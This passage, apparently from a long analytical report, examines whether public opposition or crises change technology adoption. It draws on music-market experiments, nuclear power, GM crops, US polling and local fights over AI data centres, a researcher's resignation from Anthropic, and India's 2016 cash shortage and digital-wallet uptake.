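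In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the site ranked songs by popularity, although that experiment also drew twice the proportion of women. The best songs, as measured by their success in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other outcome was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, got similar results from 2,930 mostly older participants.

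Later work suggests that the effects of bad luck may fade. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the music data and several other experiments, and found that good options that had fallen behind were recovering when the experiments ended. In his own, longer experiment, the better option eventually won every time. Salganik and colleagues had thought more participants would not have changed their results much, because their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. Van de Rijt's evidence about the long run is stronger because he let the process continue until it settled.

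*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not which they downloaded after listening. That would explain why good songs recover, as long as enough people still try them.

Choosing an AI tool is similar in some ways. There are many products, they are hard to judge without trying them, and most people start with one they have heard of. If the music results carry over, popularity would determine which tools people try, and usefulness would have more influence on which they keep. But van de Rijt's self-correction applies only when popularity does not make an option more valuable. An AI tool becomes more useful when all of one's colleagues use it, because they can share files and help one another, while a song sounds the same however many people own it. An early lead could therefore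 last longer in AI than in music.

The stakes are also very different. The typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. A hospital that buys an AI system must pay for it, retrain its staff and answer for its mistakes, so it has more reason to investigate first and finds it harder to reverse its decision. Most importantly, parliaments, regulators and supermarkets can refuse a technology on behalf of millions of people, whereas no listener could stop anyone else from downloading a song.

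### Nuclear power: accidents or cost?

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that accidents stopped. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and American regulators then issued no permits to build new reactors for three decades.

The American nuclear industry was already in trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The last order for an American reactor came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). Forty percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey 2013).

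Utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by 7 percent a year, but after the oil shocks growth fell to about 3 percent. By 1975 they had 35 percent more generating capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20 percent, so a new power station of any kind was hard to justify. Interest rates then climbed to around 20 percent, which was ruinous for projects that required billions in spending before they earned anything. Some builders had also started work with only a tenth of the design finished.

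Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree and conclude that the 1979 accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. As Koomey and Hultman accept, the accident did lead to new safety rules that raised costs and delayed reactors already under construction. Most cancellations also came after 1979, and nobody can say how many of those projects would have survived without the accident. But orders had dried up before it happened, and costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. The accident probably made a recovery less likely in an industry that was already shrinking.

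Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor went back into service in 1985. According to Physics Today, it closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire, and cheap natural gas was among the main reasons reactors closed across the country. In 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply power for Microsoft's data centres.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that worldwide growth in nuclear plants dropped immediately after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 and never recovered, mainly because of slower growth in democracies. They think the fossil fuel industry took advantage of public fear. In the United States, the industry's campaign donations increased after the disaster. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that did not exist before Chernobyl.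 Newspapers that depended more on fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions spoke against nuclear power more often, but did not speak more about other safety issues.

This is good evidence that organised interests can use a disaster, but weaker evidence that Chernobyl caused the whole decline. Makarin and colleagues count plants, while Koomey and Hultman count orders and permits, which come years earlier. Worldwide, construction of new plants had been declining since 1975, according to DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute. Reactors take five to ten years or more to build, so fewer would have opened in the later 1980s even without a disaster. Rich democracies also had fewer and fewer reasons to build. A Lund University study of the 70 largest countries, described by IIIEE, the university's environmental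 institute, found that by the 1990s every large, rich country with fast-growing electricity demand had already started using nuclear power.

National policies give a clearer view of what accidents can do, because countries responded to the same events in opposite ways.

| Country | Response to an accident | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | After Three Mile Island, voters backed a phase-out in 1980, and parliament set a deadline of 2010 | Six of 12 reactors closed, and in 2010 parliament allowed replacements for the rest |
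| Italy | After Chernobyl, voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, and the last reactors closed in 1990 | Voters rejected a return in 2011, three months after Fukushima |
| Ukraine | Parliament declared a five-year halt to new reactors in 1990 | Parliament lifted the halt in 1993 |
| France | The state kept building after Chernobyl | Nuclear power still provides about two-thirds of French electricity |
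| Germany | After Fukushima in 2011, the government closed eight of 17 reactors | The last three closed in 2023 |
| Japan | After Fukushima, every reactor was out of service by May 2012 | Operators had restarted 14 by the end of 2024 |
| China | The government suspended approvals after Fukushima | Approvals resumed in 2012, and China became the world's leading builder |

Whether opponents had a way to block nuclear power explains these differences better than the size of the disaster does. Ukraine, where Chernobyl happened, gave up its ban within three years, while Italy, more than a thousand kilometres away, closed its whole industry. Italians and Swedes could vote directly on nuclear power. In Ukraine, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, tens of thousands of people protested in 1989, and campaigners persuaded candidates in newly permitted elections to oppose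 new reactors. French governments ran a state-owned industry and never held a referendum on it.

The availability of substitutes seems to explain much of how long countries rejected nuclear power. Newly independent Ukraine was desperately short of energy, and its government was promoting nuclear power again by Chernobyl's 30th anniversary. Japan had to import expensive gas while its reactors stood idle, and it has gradually brought some of them back. Germany had plenty of coal and a growing supply of wind and solar power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the paper by Makarin and colleagues, reports that nuclear growth slowed more after Chernobyl in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. This could be because those countries had substitutes, but they also had stronger fossil fuel lobbies, and the two explanations are hard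 to separate.

Substitutes can cause harm of their own. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima caused three to eight billion euros of damage a year, because power stations burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. They also found that democracies that stopped building reactors ran old ones past their planned retirement dates, and that old reactors have more accidents. A backlash over safety may therefore have left some countries with less safe reactors.

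The effects of accidents and costs can't be fully separated, because accidents lead to rules that cost money to follow. American regulators and citizens can demand changes after construction has begun. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, whereas recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each, by Makarin and colleagues' figures. Reactors can evidently still be built quickly and cheaply after three accidents, at least where the state wants them and the public has few ways to object. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020) counts more than sixty reactors under construction after Fukushima, despite strong opposition in many wealthy Western countries. Accidents changed policy most where voters could force a closure, but cost had more influence on whether anyone wanted to build.

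### Genetically modified crops: one technology, two outcomes

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make a plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. By 2000, GM varieties covered about half of the country's soybean land and a quarter of its maize land, and by the mid-2010s they covered more than 90 percent of both. Europe had access to the same seeds at about the same time but grows almost no GM crops.

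No GM disaster explains the difference. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. Europeans had just learned to distrust officials who vouched for food, so the beef crisis probably damaged the reputation of GM food too.

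The United States also had a scare in 2000, when campaigners found that taco shells sold in shops contained a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Yet the share of US maize land planted with GM varieties rose from 25 to 40 percent over the next three years.

Opponents of GM crops had more ways to block them in Europe than in the United States. In Europe, national governments vote on whether to authorise each crop, and in 1999 several of them announced that they would stop new approvals. Approvals had already stalled, and there were no new ones until 2004. In the United States, existing agencies assessed the crops under laws already in place. No federal rule required a label for more than two decades, so shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food could hardly tell which products contained it.

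European supermarkets were at least as important as governments in the rejection of GM food. From February 1996, two British chains sold a clearly labelled tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, at a lower price than the ordinary kind. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and the other large chains followed within about a year. This looks like the crowd in Granovetter's threshold model, since one chain acted alone and each chain that followed made the remaining ones more conspicuous. The tomato paste disappeared in 1999, although it had sold well.

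American buyers had similar power when they chose to use it. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant GM potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large customers turned away from it. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat, partly because American farmers feared that customers in Japan and Europe would refuse their whole harvest. The contrast between trusting Americans and anxious Europeans is therefore only part of the explanation. Soybeans and maize mostly become animal feed, oil, syrup or fuel, which few people see as GM food, whereas people would readily see a GM potato or a loaf of bread made from GM wheat that way.

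Europe rejected GM crops mostly where it had substitutes. Conventional seed works nearly as well for European farmers, and shoppers noticed no loss. But European farms can't grow enough protein for their animals, so the European Union continued to import millions of tonnes of soybeans a year for feed, most of them GM. Those imports caused far less outrage than GM food in supermarkets.

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops has lasted almost three decades, even though the World Trade Organization ruled against its delays in approving them in 2006. One GM maize is still grown, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, European Union countries have been free to ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU has authorised, and more than half have done so. In 2023 the European Commission proposed looser rules for many gene-edited plants that contain no added genes from unrelated species, so this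 newer version of the technology may avoid the reputation of the older one.

### Products that people want for themselves

People who doubt that the public will stop AI can reasonably reply that nuclear power and GM crops offered ordinary people few visible benefits. Electricity from a reactor is the same as any other electricity, and the gains from GM seed went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Products that benefit their buyers have rarely been stopped, because satisfied users may defend them.

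People tend to accept a technology, despite its risks, when they benefit from it personally. Around 2000, many people in Britain campaigned against phone masts because they feared radiation, while sales of the phones that needed those masts boomed. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but governments have responded with seat belts, driving tests and speed limits rather than by abolishing cars. Even in Europe, people with diabetes have injected insulin from genetically modified bacteria since the 1980s, with hardly any protest.

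The rule has exceptions, usually where a product bothers people who do not use it. Supersonic airliners saved their passengers hours, but people on the ground heard the sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Google stopped selling its Glass spectacles to consumers in 2015, after bystanders objected to the built-in camera. The British tomato paste is harder to reconcile with the rule, since it was cheaper, had no known harms, and disappeared anyway. Perhaps a few pence off a tin was too small a benefit for anyone to defend. The evidence is also biased, because people remember the products that survived and forget those that regulators or retailers stopped early.

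People choose some uses of AI and have others imposed on them. An office worker who saves two hours a week with a chatbot chose to use it and would miss it, but a job applicant whom a company's software rejects had no such choice, nor did a family living next to a new data centre. They have the same reason to object as the people who lived under the flight path of a supersonic jet. They may also be able to act on it, since a town council can block a data centre by refusing planning permission, no matter how many residents use chatbots.

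## Is public opposition slowing AI?

American towns are refusing data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 of these projects. Yet developers had more capacity under construction than ever, and more Americans were using AI. Opposition has so far affected where companies build and on what terms, but there is little sign that it has reduced AI use.

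### What people tell pollsters

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August that 52 percent of adults are now more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. The share who are more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 percent. The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

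| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the 2022 survey, so the rise coincided with the chatbot's first months of public use. The total has hardly changed since, because growing worry among young adults has offset declining worry among people in their fifties and early sixties. Concern about jobs may explain part of the change among young adults. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

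People are more hostile to data centres than to AI in general. In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Gallup has never recorded opposition to a nuclear plant above 63 percent since it began asking in 2001.

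A University of Pennsylvania survey at about the same time found only 49 percent opposed to local data centres. The answer options explain most of the difference. Its respondents could choose "neither support nor oppose", and up to 30 percent did. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, compared with 72 percent in Gallup's poll. By the summer, 61 percent of all respondents in the Pennsylvania survey were opposed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, which questioned 1,320 citizens. But views of AI itself did not really change over the same four months. The share who expected it to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent.

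Some other countries are much less worried. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese figure is probably too high, because online panels in China overrepresent educated city-dwellers and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. South Korea is the better comparison because people can speak freely there.

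### Why do worried people use AI?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent between 2024 and early 2026, while concern held steady. A slight change in the question may account for some of the increase. These totals don't prove that anyone is inconsistent, because the 49 percent who use chatbots and the 52 percent who are mainly concerned could be almost entirely different people.

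Many people who worry about AI don't use it, but some use it often. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and income. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it.

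Employer requirements explain little of this. Some employers, such as Coinbase, insist that staff use AI, and 38 percent of employed adults use chatbots for their jobs. But 42 percent of all adults, or about six in seven users, use chatbots to search for information, and a quarter of adults use them for fun.

People may like using AI but worry about it partly because they distrust the companies that make it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, while 30 percent say chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent say chatbots hurt it. But South Koreans use many of the same American chatbots and worry much less, so distrust of these companies is unlikely to be the full explanation.

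People may also separate private benefit from public harm. Over the next 20 years, 40 percent of Americans expect AI to be bad for society and 16 percent expect it to be good, compared with 31 and 23 percent for themselves personally. People are much less gloomy about their own lives, as this explanation predicts, but their outlook is still negative. They also fear some personal harms. Of 13 areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, personal privacy and data security ranked worst, with 69 percent expecting a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one.

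Timing probably matters as well. The benefit of a chatbot is immediate, while Pew's questions about harm concern the next two decades. Someone can find a chatbot useful today and still fear that AI will take their job in ten years. Giving up the chatbot would deprive them of its help now without saving their job. Rising use is therefore weak evidence that people accept where AI is heading.

### More opposition and more building

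Estimates of how much construction opponents have stopped depend on whether they include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in those three months, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted only cancellations and found 25 caused by local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, the cancelled projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. That is about 4 percent of what analysts expect American data centres to need in 2035.

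Many data centre projects are late for reasons other than local opposition. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centres due to open in 2026 would be delayed, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes. Sightline's database then contained only nine cancelled projects, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026).

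Meanwhile, construction has accelerated. The property firm CBRE found a record 7,481 megawatts of capacity under construction in North America's main markets in the first half of 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Completed capacity had grown by a third. But CBRE also ranks community engagement "on par with power procurement" as a constraint on new projects, according to *CBRE*, a Data Center Frontier article on these figures.

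Opposition may still be slowing AI despite record construction. As with nuclear reactors, buildings going up today reflect decisions made some time ago, so the effects of the 2026 fights will mostly appear in later figures. And because only 1.4 percent of completed capacity is empty, a customer whose project falls through cannot easily rent space elsewhere.

Some opposition probably just moves data center projects elsewhere. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, the largest market, in capacity under construction, partly because land, permits and power are harder to get in Virginia. Developers are also planning very large sites in rural Georgia, where they are less likely to be refused.

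Opponents do best when they have legal means to block a project. S&P Global reports that in July 2026, after protests and lawsuits, a developer abandoned a 2,100-acre data centre it had planned for years near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune (2026) reports that construction began within weeks.

### New York's one-year pause

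In May 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that a temporary ban on data centres was not being considered. In July she imposed one, the first in any state, and by October it was central to her re-election campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026). For up to a year, the state will issue no new environmental permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, enough power for about 45,000 homes.

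The order is narrower than the headlines suggested. It exempts permit applications that officials had already judged complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the order is not a blanket ban.

The delay is hard to measure. Hochul said that 30 applications were pending, and Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests to connect data centres to the state's grid. But developers often request connections for projects that they never build, and some of the 30 applicants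 might have waited a year for a permit anyway. New York had also attracted few of the very largest data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026), so the national effect is likely to be small.

The pause may matter more for the terms on which companies can build afterwards. Hochul wants data centres to bring their own power or pay a premium for electricity. Her administration also suggests that each provide $1 million in local benefits per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. A developer in Indiana recently raised $5.7 billion in bonds for a 430-megawatt campus, about $13 million per megawatt. At that building cost, New York's payment would add less than a tenth. An industry group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI supports Hochul's approach and prefers it to a stricter bill from the state legislature. That bill would require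 data centres of 20 megawatts and up to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it.

Other states have rarely gone as far. By July, lawmakers in 14 of them had considered bills to ban or delay new data centres. Six of those bills had failed, and Maine's governor had vetoed another because it would have blocked a data centre in a town struggling after its mill closed. States have been more willing to withdraw subsidies. Arizona suspended new sales-tax exemptions for data centres for three years, Illinois stopped processing new agreements under its incentive programme, and Oregon restricted a property-tax break. Arizona's announcement prompted a rush of applications before the suspension began.

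### Data centres in the midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they chose to limit development in 40 of them. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) lists nine Ohio communities that voted for bans, including four whose bans apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

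The score of 40 to one overstates how strongly the country opposes data centres. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the year, 31 of which citizens had put on the ballot by petition, so most of the votes took place where opponents were already organised. Ten of the year's 50 measures were only advisory and had no legal force. A ban also applies only in the town that passes it, so a developer can try another town. Still, opposition is not confined to a few towns, since an October poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres.

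Several winning candidates had campaigned on data centres. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and took his Senate seat. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a tax break for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). These victories do not show that data centres decided the races, because Democrats did well across Texas that night.

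Polls suggest that the issue changed few votes in New York. Voters supported Hochul's pause by two to one in August, but in October only 2 percent of likely voters called AI data centres the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22 percent for the economy and 19 percent for the cost of living. The 2 percent may somewhat understate concern, because people who blame data centres for their electricity bills could well have answered "cost of living".

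### Unions and workplaces

Unions have won some of the clearest limits on AI. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the resulting contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or crediting it as a writer. The contract did not keep AI out of scriptwriting, because writers could still choose to use it if the studio agreed.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a stronger limit after a three-day strike in October 2024. Their contract, which runs to 2030, bans fully automated terminals and requires agreement on staffing for partly automated equipment. Much of that equipment uses little or no modern AI, but the contract shows that a union can keep a technology out for years if it can shut down something the whole economy needs.

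Few unions have that kind of power. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the office workers who use AI most are rarely members. Unions have also had trouble getting limits into law. California's legislature twice passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both.

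Workers without a union can resist quietly. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31 percent of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI plans, for example by refusing to use the tools. Writer has some interest in presenting resistance as a problem it can solve, and declining to use a bad tool hardly counts as undermining a plan. AI use at work has grown despite these refusals. Refusal could be one reason AI still assists so few working hours, but lack of practice and unsuitable tools would have the same effect.

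### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The dispute over data centres is mostly about land, water and electricity. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned resource use and comparatively few mentioned AI itself. In September 2026, however, a very large number of people suddenly began paying attention to the dangers of AI.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before he would have received his shares in the company, which made it harder to accuse him of acting for money. By September 13 his post had 169 million views. That was 28 times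 as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog.

Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so they are weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. Pew and the Annenberg Public Policy Center had both finished their latest surveys by July, so their next rounds will be the first to show whether the episode changed people's answers to the same questions.

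Its effect on the companies is also unclear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported that six AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House by mid-October. The public alarm may have contributed to this, but the timing is the only evidence. No company is known to have slowed its work because of the resignation.

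### Weakly felt, or close to tipping?

Many people dislike AI, but one interpretation is that few care enough to do much about it. Concern has been flat since 2023 while use has climbed. Only 2 percent of New York's voters call data centres their top issue. Local bans did well in Ohio, but campaigners for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. If that is right, politicians can satisfy the public with local payments and lower subsidies, and construction will continue.

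Opposition may instead be close to the point where each new opponent prompts others to join, as in threshold models of riots. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026. Many of the towns' measures use the same 25-megawatt limit, which suggests that campaigners copy one another. Politicians also have less reason to hold out when they see rivals win on the issue. Within two months, Hochul went from rejecting a pause to imposing one.

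However, groups also form when a developer proposes a site, and developers proposed many in 2026. These figures can't easily distinguish opposition that spreads by example from opposition that only keeps pace with construction, though better measurements could.

| What to measure | If opposition is broad but weak | If it is close to tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who name AI as their most important issue | Stays at a few percent, with brief jumps after big news | Keeps rising between news events |
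| Support for limits once people hear what they would cost in taxes, jobs or AI prices | Falls sharply | Mostly holds |
| How many of their neighbours people think are opposed | Close to the true share | Well below it, so many would speak up if they knew |
| Where new bans appear | Where developers have proposed a site | Also in nearby towns with no proposal |
| Cancelled capacity as a share of proposed capacity, leaving out projects that move elsewhere | Stays small | Rises from quarter to quarter |

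The question about neighbours would be cheap to add to an existing poll and is the most direct test of whether people are hiding their opposition. The last measure matters most for AI itself, because a project that moves from Virginia to Georgia still supplies the same computing power.

Public opinion may already have tipped against local data centres. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 81 percent of the people who took a side were opposed. Opinion on AI in general has not shifted comparably, except among the young. Frequent AI users oppose data centres almost as often as people who never use AI (60 percent compared with 64 percent), so opposition to data centres can evidently grow considerably without turning people against chatbots.

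Ohio may provide a good test. Supporters of the statewide ban hope to put it to a vote in November 2027. If they again fail to collect enough signatures, that would suggest few people care beyond their own town. If the ban passed, developers could no longer move to the next county, and politicians elsewhere would have an example to copy.

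## Do crises speed up the adoption of technology?

On the evening of November 8, 2016, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that the country's two highest-value banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4 percent of the value of cash in circulation. The government wanted to expose people who hoarded undeclared money and remove forgeries. It had kept the plan secret, so banks had far too few new notes to hand out. People could deposit their old notes but withdraw very little. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November, and the supply did not return to normal until about February 2017. People could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically.

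Some of the best evidence on whether a short crisis can permanently change the use of a technology comes from a cash shortage in India. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) followed shopkeepers who used the country's leading digital wallet, a phone app that lets customers pay by scanning a code. Joining was free, and a shop needed only a phone and a bank account. The number of payments rose by more than 150 percent in the first week and roughly doubled every week for a month. Growth slowed when cash came back, but shops did not abandon the app.

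Crises do not always speed up the adoption of technology. German firms, for example, cut their investment in advanced technology during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect of a crisis depends heavily on how large a commitment new users have to make while the future is uncertain.

### Comparing Indian districts

The government was also promoting electronic payment at the time, so the national jump in payments doesn't prove that the cash shortage caused the lasting rise. To separate the two effects, Crouzet and colleagues used the fact that the shortage was worse in some districts than in others. New notes reach the Indian public through "currency chests", bank branches that store and distribute cash for the central bank. Where banks with a chest held most of the local deposits, people got new notes sooner. This system was decades old, so nobody had designed it with the 2016 shortage in mind.

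The researchers compared wallet use before and after November 2016 in districts with many and few deposits at chest banks. The more exposed districts tended to be smaller and more rural, so the researchers controlled for population, total deposits and access to banks. In a district whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, the value of wallet payments rose by an extra 55 percent and the number of shops using the wallet by an extra 20 percent. Wallet use had moved in parallel in both kinds of district before November, and the gap persisted until the data end in June 2017. A local boom cannot explain the gap, because household spending temporarily fell more in the exposed districts.

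During the shortage, people who already had debit cards used them more, but growth in the number of cards did not clearly change. The other payment method gained new users because it was free to join, whereas shops needed a terminal and had to pay fees to accept cards.

### Why the effect outlasted the shortage

The wallet is a clear case of complementarity in adoption. Customers install the app if many shops accept it, and shops accept it if many customers have it. Crouzet and colleagues estimated how strong this effect was with a model in which a shop earns 1 from cash in normal times, and from the wallet:

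wallet profit = 0.974 + 0.062 × *X*

Here *X* is the share of shops that already use the wallet, from 0 to 1. A shop that joins alone earns 2.6 percent less than it would from cash, but if every shop joins, each earns 3.6 percent more. In normal times the wallet therefore breaks even when about 42 percent of shops use it. Below that level, each shop has a reason to wait for the others, even though all would gain if every shop joined.

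By the model's estimate, the shortage initially cut the profit from cash by 21.5 percent. This made the wallet the better choice even for a shop that joined alone, so shops no longer had a reason to wait. When cash returned, the people who had joined during the shortage made the wallet more attractive to shops that had not yet joined. Shopkeepers who expected use to keep growing could also reasonably join before it reached 42 percent.

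Shops kept adopting electronic payment at a higher rate in the exposed districts through the spring, long after the cash machines were full again. A simpler explanation, that shops had gone to the trouble of switching and did not bother to switch back, would account for existing users staying but not for new ones joining. The researchers also surveyed about 430 Indian adults who had taken up electronic payment during the shortage. Three-quarters said that its growing use by shops or customers was an important reason, 56 percent mentioned the shortage, and 44 percent had learned about it from friends or family. These respondents came from an online work platform and do not represent the country, but their answers fit the model.

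By the end of May 2017, the average share of shops using the wallet had risen by about 6.5 percentage points. In the model, the rise would have been about 3 points smaller without complementarity, and use would already have been falling, so the estimate is that complementarity accounts for about 45 percent of the increase. That figure depends on how long the shortage made people value cash less. If the effect took eight months to fade instead of three, complementarity would account for only about 25 percent.

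### Why some places gained little

Before the shortage, nine Indian cities each had more than 500 shops using the wallet. Among districts in the same state, each additional 50 kilometres from the nearest of these cities reduced the rise in wallet payments by about 19 percent. In districts far from these cities, cash came back before enough shops had joined to keep use of the wallet growing.

Distance is an imperfect test, since people near big cities may simply like new technology more. But if that explained the result, distance should also have predicted changes in the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, and it did not.

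*Digital adoption during COVID-19* (Calvino, Criscuolo and Ughi, 2024) found a similar pattern among European firms in the pandemic. In 20 countries, firms that were already larger, more productive and more digital were more likely to add digital technologies in 2020 and 2021. Being ready also seems to have helped firms in Türkiye. Those that had spent more on digital goods and services before the pandemic had 4 percent higher sales and 2 percent higher employment than similar firms that had spent less (Akgunduz, Karasoy and colleagues, 2026, *Digital renaissance amidst crisis*). A crisis may therefore widen the gap between early adopters and other firms.

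Both the length and the severity of India's cash shortage mattered. Crouzet and colleagues used their model to compare the actual shortage with milder, longer ones that would have deprived people of about the same amount of cash in total.

| Cash shortage | Initial loss of profit from cash | Time for half the shortage to fade | Average rise in share of shops using the wallet | Spread between districts (standard deviation) |
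|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 21.5% | 0.9 months | 6.4 points | 18.6 points |
| Milder and longer, chosen to raise average use the most | 14.2% | 1.4 months | 8.8 points | 23.6 points |
| Milder and longer still, chosen to limit differences between districts too | 10.7% | 1.9 months | 7.8 points | 19.9 points |

A likely reason for the larger gains is that shopkeepers rarely reconsider how they take payment, only about once every six months in the model, so most of them never face the choice during a very brief shortage. If the government had replaced the notes in one month, as it first intended, wallet use would have risen by only about 1 point.

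The researchers write in their introduction that a milder, longer shortage would also have made adoption more even across the country. But in their own estimates, adoption varies more between districts under both alternatives than under the actual shortage. The average gain is better supported, though it comes from a model, not a second experiment.

Cancelling the currency did too much economic harm to be a good way to promote a payment app. Crouzet and colleagues cite an estimate that the cash shortage reduced India's output by about 3 percent.

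### What German firms put off

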